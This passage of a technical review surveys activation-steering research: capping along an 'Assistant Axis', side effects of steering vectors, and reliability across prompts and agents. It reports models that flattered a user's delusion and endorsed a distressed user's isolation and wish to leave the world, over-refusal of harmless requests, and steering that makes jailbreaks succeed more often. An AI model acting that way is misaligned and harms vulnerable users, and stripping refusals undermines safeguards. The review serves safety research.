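To test whether low projections are related to harmful replies, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which Qwen played a role, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Replies were more often harmful when the opening exchange had a lower projection, with a correlation magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end of the axis. Further away, their frequency also depended on the role. Angel and demon lay at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A low projection is therefore not harmful in itself, because the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character and captures little about which character it has moved to.

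The coding conversations showed little drift, but they were short. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, in which the model works as an agent over many steps. Some models' personas changed almost immediately, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed at all. The study measured behaviour rather than projections onto the Assistant Axis, so it does not show that the models moved along that axis. Its results suggest that short coding chats are a poor guide to long sessions.

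### The rule for one token

Activation capping updates each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection p, and τ is the threshold. The minimum is zero when p is above τ and negative when p is below it, so the rule keeps p from falling below τ.

*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how training text shapes a model's trust in its users, lists the thresholds that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen. The floor at the first edited layer is 32.5. Suppose two tokens there have projections of 40 and 20.

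| Step | Token above τ | Token below τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection p | 40 | 20 |
| p − τ | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| min(p − τ, 0) | 0 | −12.5 |
| Change to h | none | add 12.5 times v |
| New projection | 40 | 32.5 |

The released files store the direction reversed, pointing away from the assistant, so the same edit appears in the code as a cap at −32.5. Meek and colleagues apply the same rule to a different direction in their caps against reward hacking.

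Each layer has its own axis and floor, and the eight floors for Qwen range from 21 to 64.5. Lu and colleagues had to edit several layers at once to get a useful effect, probably because later layers can lower the projection again.

### Calibration and results

Lu and colleagues tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 replies. They also varied how many neighbouring layers they edited and how deep in the model those layers were. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and keeping capability. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They released no capping setting for Gemma.

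The harm test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts covering 44 kinds of harm. Each told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply, then asked a question suited to that persona. The judge was another language model, which agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 sampled replies. Four benchmarks measured capability:

| Benchmark | Ability | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
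| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no measured loss of capability, and some settings slightly raised some scores. Anthropic, where three of the five authors worked, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the research.

Many responses are still harmful after capping. Before any edit, the jailbreaks succeeded on 65.3% to 88.5% of prompts, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%, and a 50% reduction would leave 33% to 44%. Without a jailbreak, only 0.5% to 4.5% of responses to the same kinds of question were harmful. Capping therefore makes these attacks much less reliable, but an attacker who can try several prompts would still probably succeed.

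The jailbreaks also suit the method, since they all work by changing the model's persona. *Social Priors* tested a problem with a different cause by fine-tuning Qwen 3 32B on invented documents about why people use AI, including a set that described users as manipulative. The model trained on that set drifted furthest from the assistant end. Capping hardly changed its belief in the documents' claims, and the average amount it sent in a trust game fell from $4.01 to $3.29. A model can therefore meet the floor and still act on bad beliefs from its training.

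The published figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Lu and colleagues picked the settings that did best on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, then reported results on those same tests. Some of the chosen settings' advantage may be luck, but with 1,100 prompts, luck alone is unlikely to explain a reduction as large as 50% or 60%.

The finding that capping did not reduce capability is less secure, because the selection favoured settings whose scores happened not to fall. The researchers also ranked settings by the sum of the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. When they ran a related comparison with different inference software, scores were consistently 2% to 3% lower, and capping reduced capability more. A safer conclusion is that capping caused no large loss on these tests.

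The benchmarks also compare capping only with the unedited model. Anthropic argues that constantly steering towards the assistant risks harming capability, which is why the researchers developed a lighter edit. This concern is reasonable because strong additions have done damage elsewhere, but the study did not measure how much addition would have reduced capability for the same reduction in harm.

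### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also tested capping on conversations that had gone wrong. They kept the user's messages, applied the chosen setting at every token and let the model write new replies.

In one conversation, a user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user pushed back. After the user mentioned their family was worried, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged throughout and encouraged healthier behaviour.

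Two other conversations involved users in emotional distress. Qwen presented itself as one user's only confidant, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. Llama gradually took on the role of another user's companion and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified its user's messages as signs of serious distress.

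A fourth replay used a jailbreak that told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Without capping, the projection started low and rose as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of its attempts. With capping, Qwen still took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, and its projection did not drop at the start. The researchers measured projections at the middle layer, before the edited layers, so the edit could affect the measurement only through the words Qwen wrote. The higher projection therefore reflects a change in the conversation rather than the floor's direct effect on the activations.

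Replaying fixed messages makes the comparison cleaner, because both versions of the model receive the same user messages. But the user wrote those messages in response to the unedited model, so once the capped model gives a different reply, the next message answers something it never said. A real user who received a cautious reply might calm down, leave or press harder, and the replay can't show any of these reactions. It also can't show whether the capped model would have prevented the crisis, only how it responds to a user who reaches the crisis anyway.

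Lu and colleagues say that the fixed messages did not dramatically disrupt the conversations, and these messages may be a demanding test for a model so sensitive to the latest message. But there were only a few cases, and the researchers chose them because the unedited model had behaved badly. They also used these cases to confirm their choice of setting, so the replays are not a fully independent check. New conversations in which the simulated user responds to the capped model would give a better estimate of how often capping prevents harm.

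### How often the floor acts

Anthropic's description of capping as a "light-touch" intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched is doubtful. Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile, which serves as the threshold, lies close to the default assistant's mean projection. If the projections of the assistant's ordinary replies are spread evenly around that mean, a floor there would raise about half of them.

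The 25th percentile used for the floor is probably counted from the assistant end, so about three quarters of the calibration replies would fall below the floor, instead of the usual one quarter. The released direction points away from the assistant, and Lu and colleagues describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, which makes sense only if lower percentiles are nearer the assistant. Nearly all the calibration replies came from prompts that asked the model to play a role or show a trait, so the percentile does not describe the range of normal conversation.

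The thresholds also seem to come from averages over whole replies. Lu and colleagues do not state this, but they count one sample per reply, and their released code extracts the mean activations for each reply. But the edit acts on single tokens, whose activations vary more than these averages do.

Suppose a normal reply has an average projection of 35, above the floor of 32.5, and its tokens' projections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A floor applied to the average would not change this reply. A floor applied to each token would raise about 40% of them and lift the average to nearly 38, moving a reply that was already within the normal range further towards the assistant end.

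*Social Priors* directly measured how often the floor acts. With the released Qwen setting, it acted on 32% to 43% of positions in generated text, counting each token at each edited layer separately, and on 56% to 75% at the last token of the prompt. The prompts were trust games, lotteries and questions about beliefs, and most of the models had been fine-tuned in ways that moved them away from the assistant. The floor may act less often in ordinary chat with an unmodified model, but it acted often in these tests. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's average default activation is above the floor in English but below it in 30 other languages. The English result is consistent with a floor that leaves the average reply alone while still editing many of its tokens.

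The benchmark scores suggest that frequent edits do little harm to Qwen and Llama. But frequent edits do weaken the argument that capping is safe because it rarely acts. A developer who wanted capping to act rarely could measure individual tokens in ordinary assistant replies, set the threshold so that only a small share of them fall below it, and then test how much of the protection remained.

### Role-play, fiction and warmth

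Keeping a model within a fixed range limits any departure from the assistant persona, even when users ask for one, as they often do. In *Activation Capping*, the blogger uday argues that the method makes a model more stable but less expressive, because the drift that leads to delusion is also a source of creativity and emotional connection.

Some of the study's results support this concern. Emotional disclosures lowered the projection, and so did requests for a particular authorial voice, including one for a rougher and more ironic text. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users wanted specific creative voices. The floor is therefore likely to act on legitimate creative and emotional requests.

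The evidence on what capping removes is mixed. Lu and colleagues added the axis to models that had not yet had assistant training and asked them to describe themselves. Llama used words such as "creative" and "curious" less often, and Gemma used "energetic" and "enthusiastic" less. But both models more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful, and more often gave their purpose as a supportive job such as therapist. If capping has similar effects, it may reduce imagination more than kindness, though a floor in a finished assistant may have different effects.

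The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills, and the chosen settings kept overall performance intact. But in EQ-Bench, a model rates the emotions of characters in a dialogue, and it could do this well and still write cold replies or flat fiction. None of the four benchmarks measures the quality of stories or harmless role-play.

Lu and colleagues concede that some alternative personas are harmless, that the right response to a vulnerable user is outside the scope of their work, and that the capped replies are not necessarily the best ones. But they argue that the original replies in the distress cases were clearly wrong, and that developers need more control when the stakes are that high. In the replays, capped Qwen could still play a role and offer comfort. Lu and colleagues suggest having a language model compare edited and unedited replies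 side by side, which could also measure how capping affects fiction and role-play.

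## Side effects and capability loss

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), call an edit specific if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, survive the edit.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive. An edit that stops a model refusing harmless requests should leave it refusing harmful ones.
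- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks.

Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight included tests of general specificity, two of control specificity, and none of robust specificity.

### Choosing a strength under a loss budget

In a study from November 2026, Raj treats general specificity as a limit that the developer sets in advance. The developer decides how much accuracy the model may lose, then looks for the most effective edit within that budget. Raj tried this with contrastive activation addition on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each behaviour was steered both up and down, which gives 56 combinations. The procedure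 has five steps:

1. One set of examples provides a vector for each behaviour at every layer.
2. A second set determines the layer, which is the one where strengths between −2 and 2 move the behaviour furthest in the two directions combined. Capability plays no part in this choice.
3. The model edited at that layer takes three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday event continues). For each test, Raj calculates a 95% confidence bound on how far accuracy may have fallen. A strength is within a 3-point budget only if none of the three bounds exceeds 3 points.
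4. The strength within budget that has the largest effect on the behaviour becomes the operating point. If no strength is both useful and affordable, the model stays unedited.
5. Raj freezes the operating point and retests it on new questions about the behaviour and new questions from the same three tests. It survives if the behaviour still moves the right way and all three bounds are still within budget.

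| Budget | Operating points with an edit | Survived the retest | Share of edits | Share of all 56 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The edits changed behaviour almost as much in the retest as when Raj selected them, moving the probability of the matching answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 at selection. Under the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 edits kept their effect, but only nine stayed within the permitted capability loss.

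Some of those failures may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit corrected 45 of 1,500 answers and spoiled another 45. Accuracy would stay the same, but the confidence bound would still allow for a loss of more than 1 point, so the edit would fail. Tests of this size may be too small to verify a 1-point limit.

### What the budget left unprotected

Raj then tested the edits chosen under the 3-point budget on two benchmarks that had not been used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%. Both losses tended to be larger for stronger edits. Because the mathematics test had only 64 questions, the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, but the average fall was far larger than the 3-point budget.

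In the three protected tests, the model chooses among given answers, whereas in a mathematics problem it must write out its reasoning with the edit acting on every token. Small errors can therefore build up, which probably explains part of the difference. Long outputs can also fail to end. In a free-writing test, Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1 8B, because at least one reply in each never ended.

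Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, including language quality, general abilities and safety, and found that the total generally grew with the edit's effect on its target. Edits trained for their purpose did better than those computed directly from activations. Some weak edits even improved scores on measures they did not target, and reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. Side effects therefore depend partly on what the direction represents, not only on damage from pushing activations out of their normal range.

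Raj's control experiments suggest the same for the intended effects. The behaviour barely changed with random vectors of the same length, or with shuffled vectors, which were built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as positive. The learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors at 96% of operating points, but beat that of the shuffled vectors at only 72%. A likely reason, given in *SteerCheck* (2026), is that shuffling can leave much of the original direction in place. Swapping makes most of the differences cancel, but the remainder may still point along or against the original direction, and rescaling restores it to full length. A comparison with shuffled vectors can therefore understate how specific an effect is.

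### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues measured control specificity on a much larger scale, using 67 behaviours that range from concision and initiative to detecting harmful intent. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found vectors that reliably steered 47 to 52 of these behaviours, then measured how each vector affected all the other behaviours.

For each vector, the researchers found the range of strengths over which the model still wrote normal text, and tested five strengths across that range on 96 prompts. A second language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the side effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B as the slope of B's score against the strength, multiplied by the width of the range. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

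Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

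A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to initiative and detailed explanation, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects across all three models. Steering almost any behaviour may therefore also make replies more or less elaborate. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

The effects were also asymmetric. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer therefore cannot assume that testing how one behaviour affects another also covers the reverse effect.

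A language model assigned these scores. A second model's scores agreed closely with them, but blind human ratings gave the same ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. The evidence that side effects are common is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular side effect.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Developers often compare two vectors by cosine similarity, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict when adding one vector strengthens the other's behavior but the reverse weakens it. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and that the best of several variants explained 23%.

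Their own forecast uses only text from the unedited model. They train a matrix W to predict an activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also train a probe r for each behaviour, a direction along which the later activation predicts the behaviour's score. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

The product Wv estimates the push at the later layer, and its inner product with r estimates how much the push will change the probe's reading. If the result is positive, the behaviour should increase. Because v describes how to cause one behaviour and r describes how to detect another, the forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A.

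For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast had the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking effects, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, while two halves of the measured data correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. It also identified the largest effects less accurately than a simple average of how strongly each behaviour had responded to other vectors. A developer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test, but it misses too much to replace the tests.

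### Anthropic's 29 features

Researchers had seen unexpected side effects well before these matrices. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 SAE features, mostly related to social bias and politics, in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers describe the edit as adding a constant along the feature's direction throughout the prompt and the reply, and they varied its strength from −20 to 20.

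For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, steering a feature often affected topics that its label did not mention. Moving a feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

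Anthropic points out that a feature that detects one topic may also affect the model's answers on other topics. But a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias in the test without lowering accuracy on it. All these results come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so small differences may be noise.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Developers who steer a model for some other purpose expect it to keep refusing harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors made by contrastive activation addition in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. The vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour steered.

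*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) gives fuller figures for vectors that steer corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. The averages cover the three behaviours and seven conditions (the plain request and six kinds of jailbreak). The last two rows show attempts to repair the vectors.

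| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Worst case | Qwen2.5 14B, average | Worst case | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Corrected by CAST | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

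Simple safety tests would have missed most of this on the Qwen models. Without a jailbreak, unsafe replies to the harmful questions rose by only 0.6 points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger one, compared with 8 points on Llama.

Goyal and Daumé found the same gap with edits whose purpose was closer to refusal. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. Their examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the edit would preserve those refusals. They compared four additive methods with one that ablates the false-refusal direction after removing whatever it shares with the direction for justified refusals. The table compares that ablation with adding a difference in means. The unedited rows show percentages, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

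| Model | Edit | Borderline requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 84 | 97 | 55 |
| | Addition | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| | Ablation | +9 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 84 | 88 | 60 |
| | Addition | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| | Ablation | +7 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 68 | 95 | 92 |
| | Addition | +32 | −8 | −15 |
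| | Ablation | +28 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 63 | 92 | 60 |
| | Addition | +18 | +4 | −16 |
| | Ablation | +9 | +4 | −10 |

General and control specificity were mostly good. MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed under either edit, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. Robust specificity failed in all 20 combinations of model and method, with jailbreak success rising by 5 to 30 points.

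This may happen because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of disguised requests lie close to those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones. Adding jailbreaks to the examples might help, but the correction may not work on new attacks.

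### Removing the part of a vector that weakens refusal

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to overlap between steering vectors and the directions that control refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the vector helped only modestly in Li and Kasneci's tests. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. The two groups used different behaviours and measures, but both results suggest that checking one known direction is not enough.

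Li and Kasneci's alternative, CAST, learns which direction to remove. If r is a unit vector, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r

rescaled to the length of v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), subtraction gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5). Training looks for the r that best restores refusal of harmful prompts, subject to two limits. The corrected vector must keep the model's output close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. Whenever a candidate breaks a limit, the penalty for doing so rises.

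On both Qwen models, the corrected vectors brought the average rate of unsafe replies below that of the unedited model, and on Llama they brought it to within 1 point. The correction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of their original effect on the target behaviour. The refusal rate on borderline harmless requests was at most 3.2 points above that of the unedited model.

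Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. In their ablation for corrigibility on Llama, however, dropping the limit on false refusals raised false refusals by 13 points. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points and reversed the effect on the target behaviour. The parts are therefore separable only with careful training, which the developer must repeat for each vector. The main tests also cover only the three behaviours that were easiest to steer.

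### The least disruptive edit

CAST corrects the vector in advance, whereas COAST looks for the least disruptive way to edit each activation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases COAST on the fact that many possible edited activations have the same projection onto the target direction.

Let h be the original activation and d the target direction, both scaled to length one, and let x be the edited activation. COAST requires x to have length one and a fixed projection, d·x = α. If f is the direction of some other feature, the edit changes the activation's projection onto f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all other features gives the collateral damage:

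average of (f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ and describes how the features are spread through activation space. Nobody can list every feature, so Nguyen and colleagues replace it with the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This gives more weight to changes along directions in which ordinary activations have large components.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, d points along the first, h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the target projection onto d is α = 0.6. Rotating h towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a change in the second coordinate does nine times as much damage as an equal change in the third, the damage outside the target coordinate is 9 × 0.12² + 0.16², or about 0.16. The activation (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) has the same projection and almost the same length, but its damage is only about 0.07 because it changes the second coordinate less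 and the third more. COAST starts from the rotated activation and moves in small steps towards the point with the least damage. It slowed the models by 0.9% to 4.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each method made four models comply with harmful requests, and how much accuracy the models lost on six general tests. At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than addition, but it was hardly better than plain rotation. Switching from rotation to COAST changed average accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.33 points, and the success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. Nearly all the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length and setting its angle to d directly, which both COAST and rotation do.

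It is also unclear whether Σ weights changes correctly. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is, uses the inverse of a similar matrix. It therefore penalises changes most where activations normally vary least, roughly the opposite of what COAST does. In support of their measure, Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy fell as measured damage rose on all six tests on Qwen2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they obtained those data points by varying the strength of the edits, so almost any measure of an edit's size would rise as accuracy fell.

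### What is known about clamps, caps and transport maps

Most of these audits concern addition. Raj, Ong and colleagues, and Li and Kasneci used only addition, and none of the 23 methods Yang and colleagues compared is a clamp or cap. COAST provides some indirect evidence about clamps, because fixing α for every token clamps the angle to d. Goyal and Daumé's ablation, a clamp to zero, weakened resistance to jailbreaks by 3 to 6 points less than the difference in means did. But it also used a different direction, and it was less effective at its main task on three of the four models.

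The broadest evidence on clamps comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*. They steered three models for bias, hallucination or compliance with harmful requests, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They call unintended change "entanglement" and calculate it as the square root of the average squared change over the datasets outside the target area. The table gives improvement on the target divided by entanglement for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in that order. A negative value means the target behaviour got worse.

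| Method | Edit | Bias | Hallucination | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIM | Clamp to zero | 5.22, 5.46, 6.76 | −0.66, 0.31, 0.49 | –, 6.50, 4.48 |
| ACE | Clamp to a chosen value | 2.00, 4.08, 2.09 | −0.96, 0.32, 1.16 | 5.96, 7.72, 9.40 |
| CAA | Addition | −0.41, 4.14, −0.05 | 0.04, 0.77, 0.23 | 0.00, 0.87, 0.16 |
| PCA | Addition | 1.77, 2.12, 5.18 | −0.79, 1.71, 0.57 | −0.25, 0.53, 0.19 |
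| LAT | Addition | 7.05, 1.40, 8.70 | −0.31, 0.19, 0.89 | −0.73, −0.28, 0.30 |

The clamps had much better ratios for compliance with harmful requests, but neither type of edit was consistently better for bias or hallucination. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operator, because the methods differ in other ways too. For example, DIM acts at every layer and on every token, while CAA acts at one layer and only after the user's instruction. An edit that does very little can also have a good ratio if its side effects are even smaller.

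Siu and colleagues found that, whichever target they chose, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours such as sycophancy, along with moral and political judgments, changed the most. A developer who tested a clamp only on reasoning benchmarks would miss its largest side effects. Gated edits had less entanglement than ungated edits chosen without a limit on divergence and were about as effective, except when the target was bias.

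Evidence on other clamps mainly concerns general specificity. O'Brien and colleagues found large capability losses when they held a refusal feature at a high value, while Lu and colleagues found that capping caused no measured loss on four benchmarks. Herbster and colleagues tested selective edits, which usually preserved more capability than addition did. The tests of transport maps described earlier measured fluency and general knowledge as well as the target behaviour.

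No one seems to have measured how a cap, floor or transport map affects dozens of untargeted behaviours, or checked whether one fitted for an unrelated purpose makes jailbreaks easier. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks, but their edit was meant to resist them. A cap may well have fewer side effects than addition, as Meek and colleagues argue, but if its direction overlaps with refusal, it could still weaken refusal on the tokens where it acts, which may include those where refusal matters most. Researchers could settle much of this by running Ong and colleagues' protocol with a range of thresholds instead of a range of strengths.

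## Reliability across prompts, languages and models

Developers set an operating point using one collection of text and then apply it to text that may be quite different. A vector computed from English multiple-choice questions might steer a coding agent or a conversation in Swahili. Even when the text is similar, an edit that works on average can fail on particular inputs.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

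Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's output score for the answer that matched the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and measured how this difference changed as they raised the steering strength. On some questions the difference fell, which they called "anti-steerability", a term they coined. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

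The question format explains part of the problem. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though the training data used both labels equally often.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

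A positive average can hide questions on which the edit weakens the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Suppose an edit changes the score difference on ten questions by +5, +4, +4, +3, +3, +1, +1, −1, −2 and −2. The average change is +1.6, but the edit weakens the behaviour on three of the ten questions. If the model responds in proportion to the edit's strength, doubling the strength raises the average to +3.2 but also doubles the three reversals. A reversal changes the answer only if the model was already close to switching. A fall of 2 changes the answer to a question that starts at +1, but not to one that starts at +6.

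In Braun's thesis, the average change in the six most steerable datasets ranged from +2.12 to +3.15, yet 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

Changing the training prompts affected which inputs moved the wrong way more than how many did. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples, and the share of these anti-steerable inputs stayed between 29% and 43%. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their results on individual questions matched much less closely.

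In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Multiplying the vector by 8 shifted the scores on almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

The one-third figure comes from multiple-choice answers by a model released in 2023, so it may not apply to free writing or newer models. It still shows why developers should report the share of inputs that get worse as well as the average effect.

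### Predicting where an edit will work

In tests by Braun and colleagues, one of two properties of the training examples that predicted success was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs of examples. If one pair differs by (4, 0) and another by (−2, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the second pair's difference. Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement, and fewer of their inputs were anti-steerable.

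The other is how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections of the two groups, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. For the warm and cold replies in the first section, d′ is about 5, so the groups are far apart compared with their spread. When the groups overlap, a single direction describes the behaviour poorly, and adding it has less predictable effects.

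Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of the two groups and the success of steering. But they measured separation as the gap between the means, without dividing by the spread. A gap of 4 with a spread of 4 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives 4. They also graded how strongly a trait appeared in free text, whereas Braun and colleagues measured how far steering changed the scores of fixed answers. Both results could be correct, but the predictors need testing on free text before developers rely on them there.

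Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to predict steering success without training. The method applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and checks how often this already gives the right next word. Across 24 concepts, accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. Accuracy measured on Gemma 2 2B also predicted the effect on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steering success depends more on the dataset than on the model. Billa tested only single-word answers.

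These measures describe a whole behaviour and cannot identify which inputs will fail. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to predict the outcome of each reply from the activations at its first few tokens. Their classifier, trained on 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, sorts edits into too weak, successful and too strong. On new concepts it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifier could save time when choosing a strength, but it is too inaccurate to be the only safeguard.

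### New prompts, agents and harder problems

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt changed. In some tests, they computed a vector without extra instructions, then applied it with a user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In others, they computed the vector under a system prompt that pushed the behaviour one way and applied it under a user message that pushed the other way. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, but they were less effective on average, especially on Qwen. They transferred best when the unedited model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, because developers most need an edit when a prompt has changed the model's behaviour.

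The strength may also need to change when a chatbot becomes an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how much strength a vector needed to reach half its full effect, first in single-turn chat and then in an agent setup with tools and several turns. Some vectors induced refusal and others bypassed it. Strengths are comparable only within a row, because each model has its own scale.

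| Model | Aim | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in agent | Agent as share of chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
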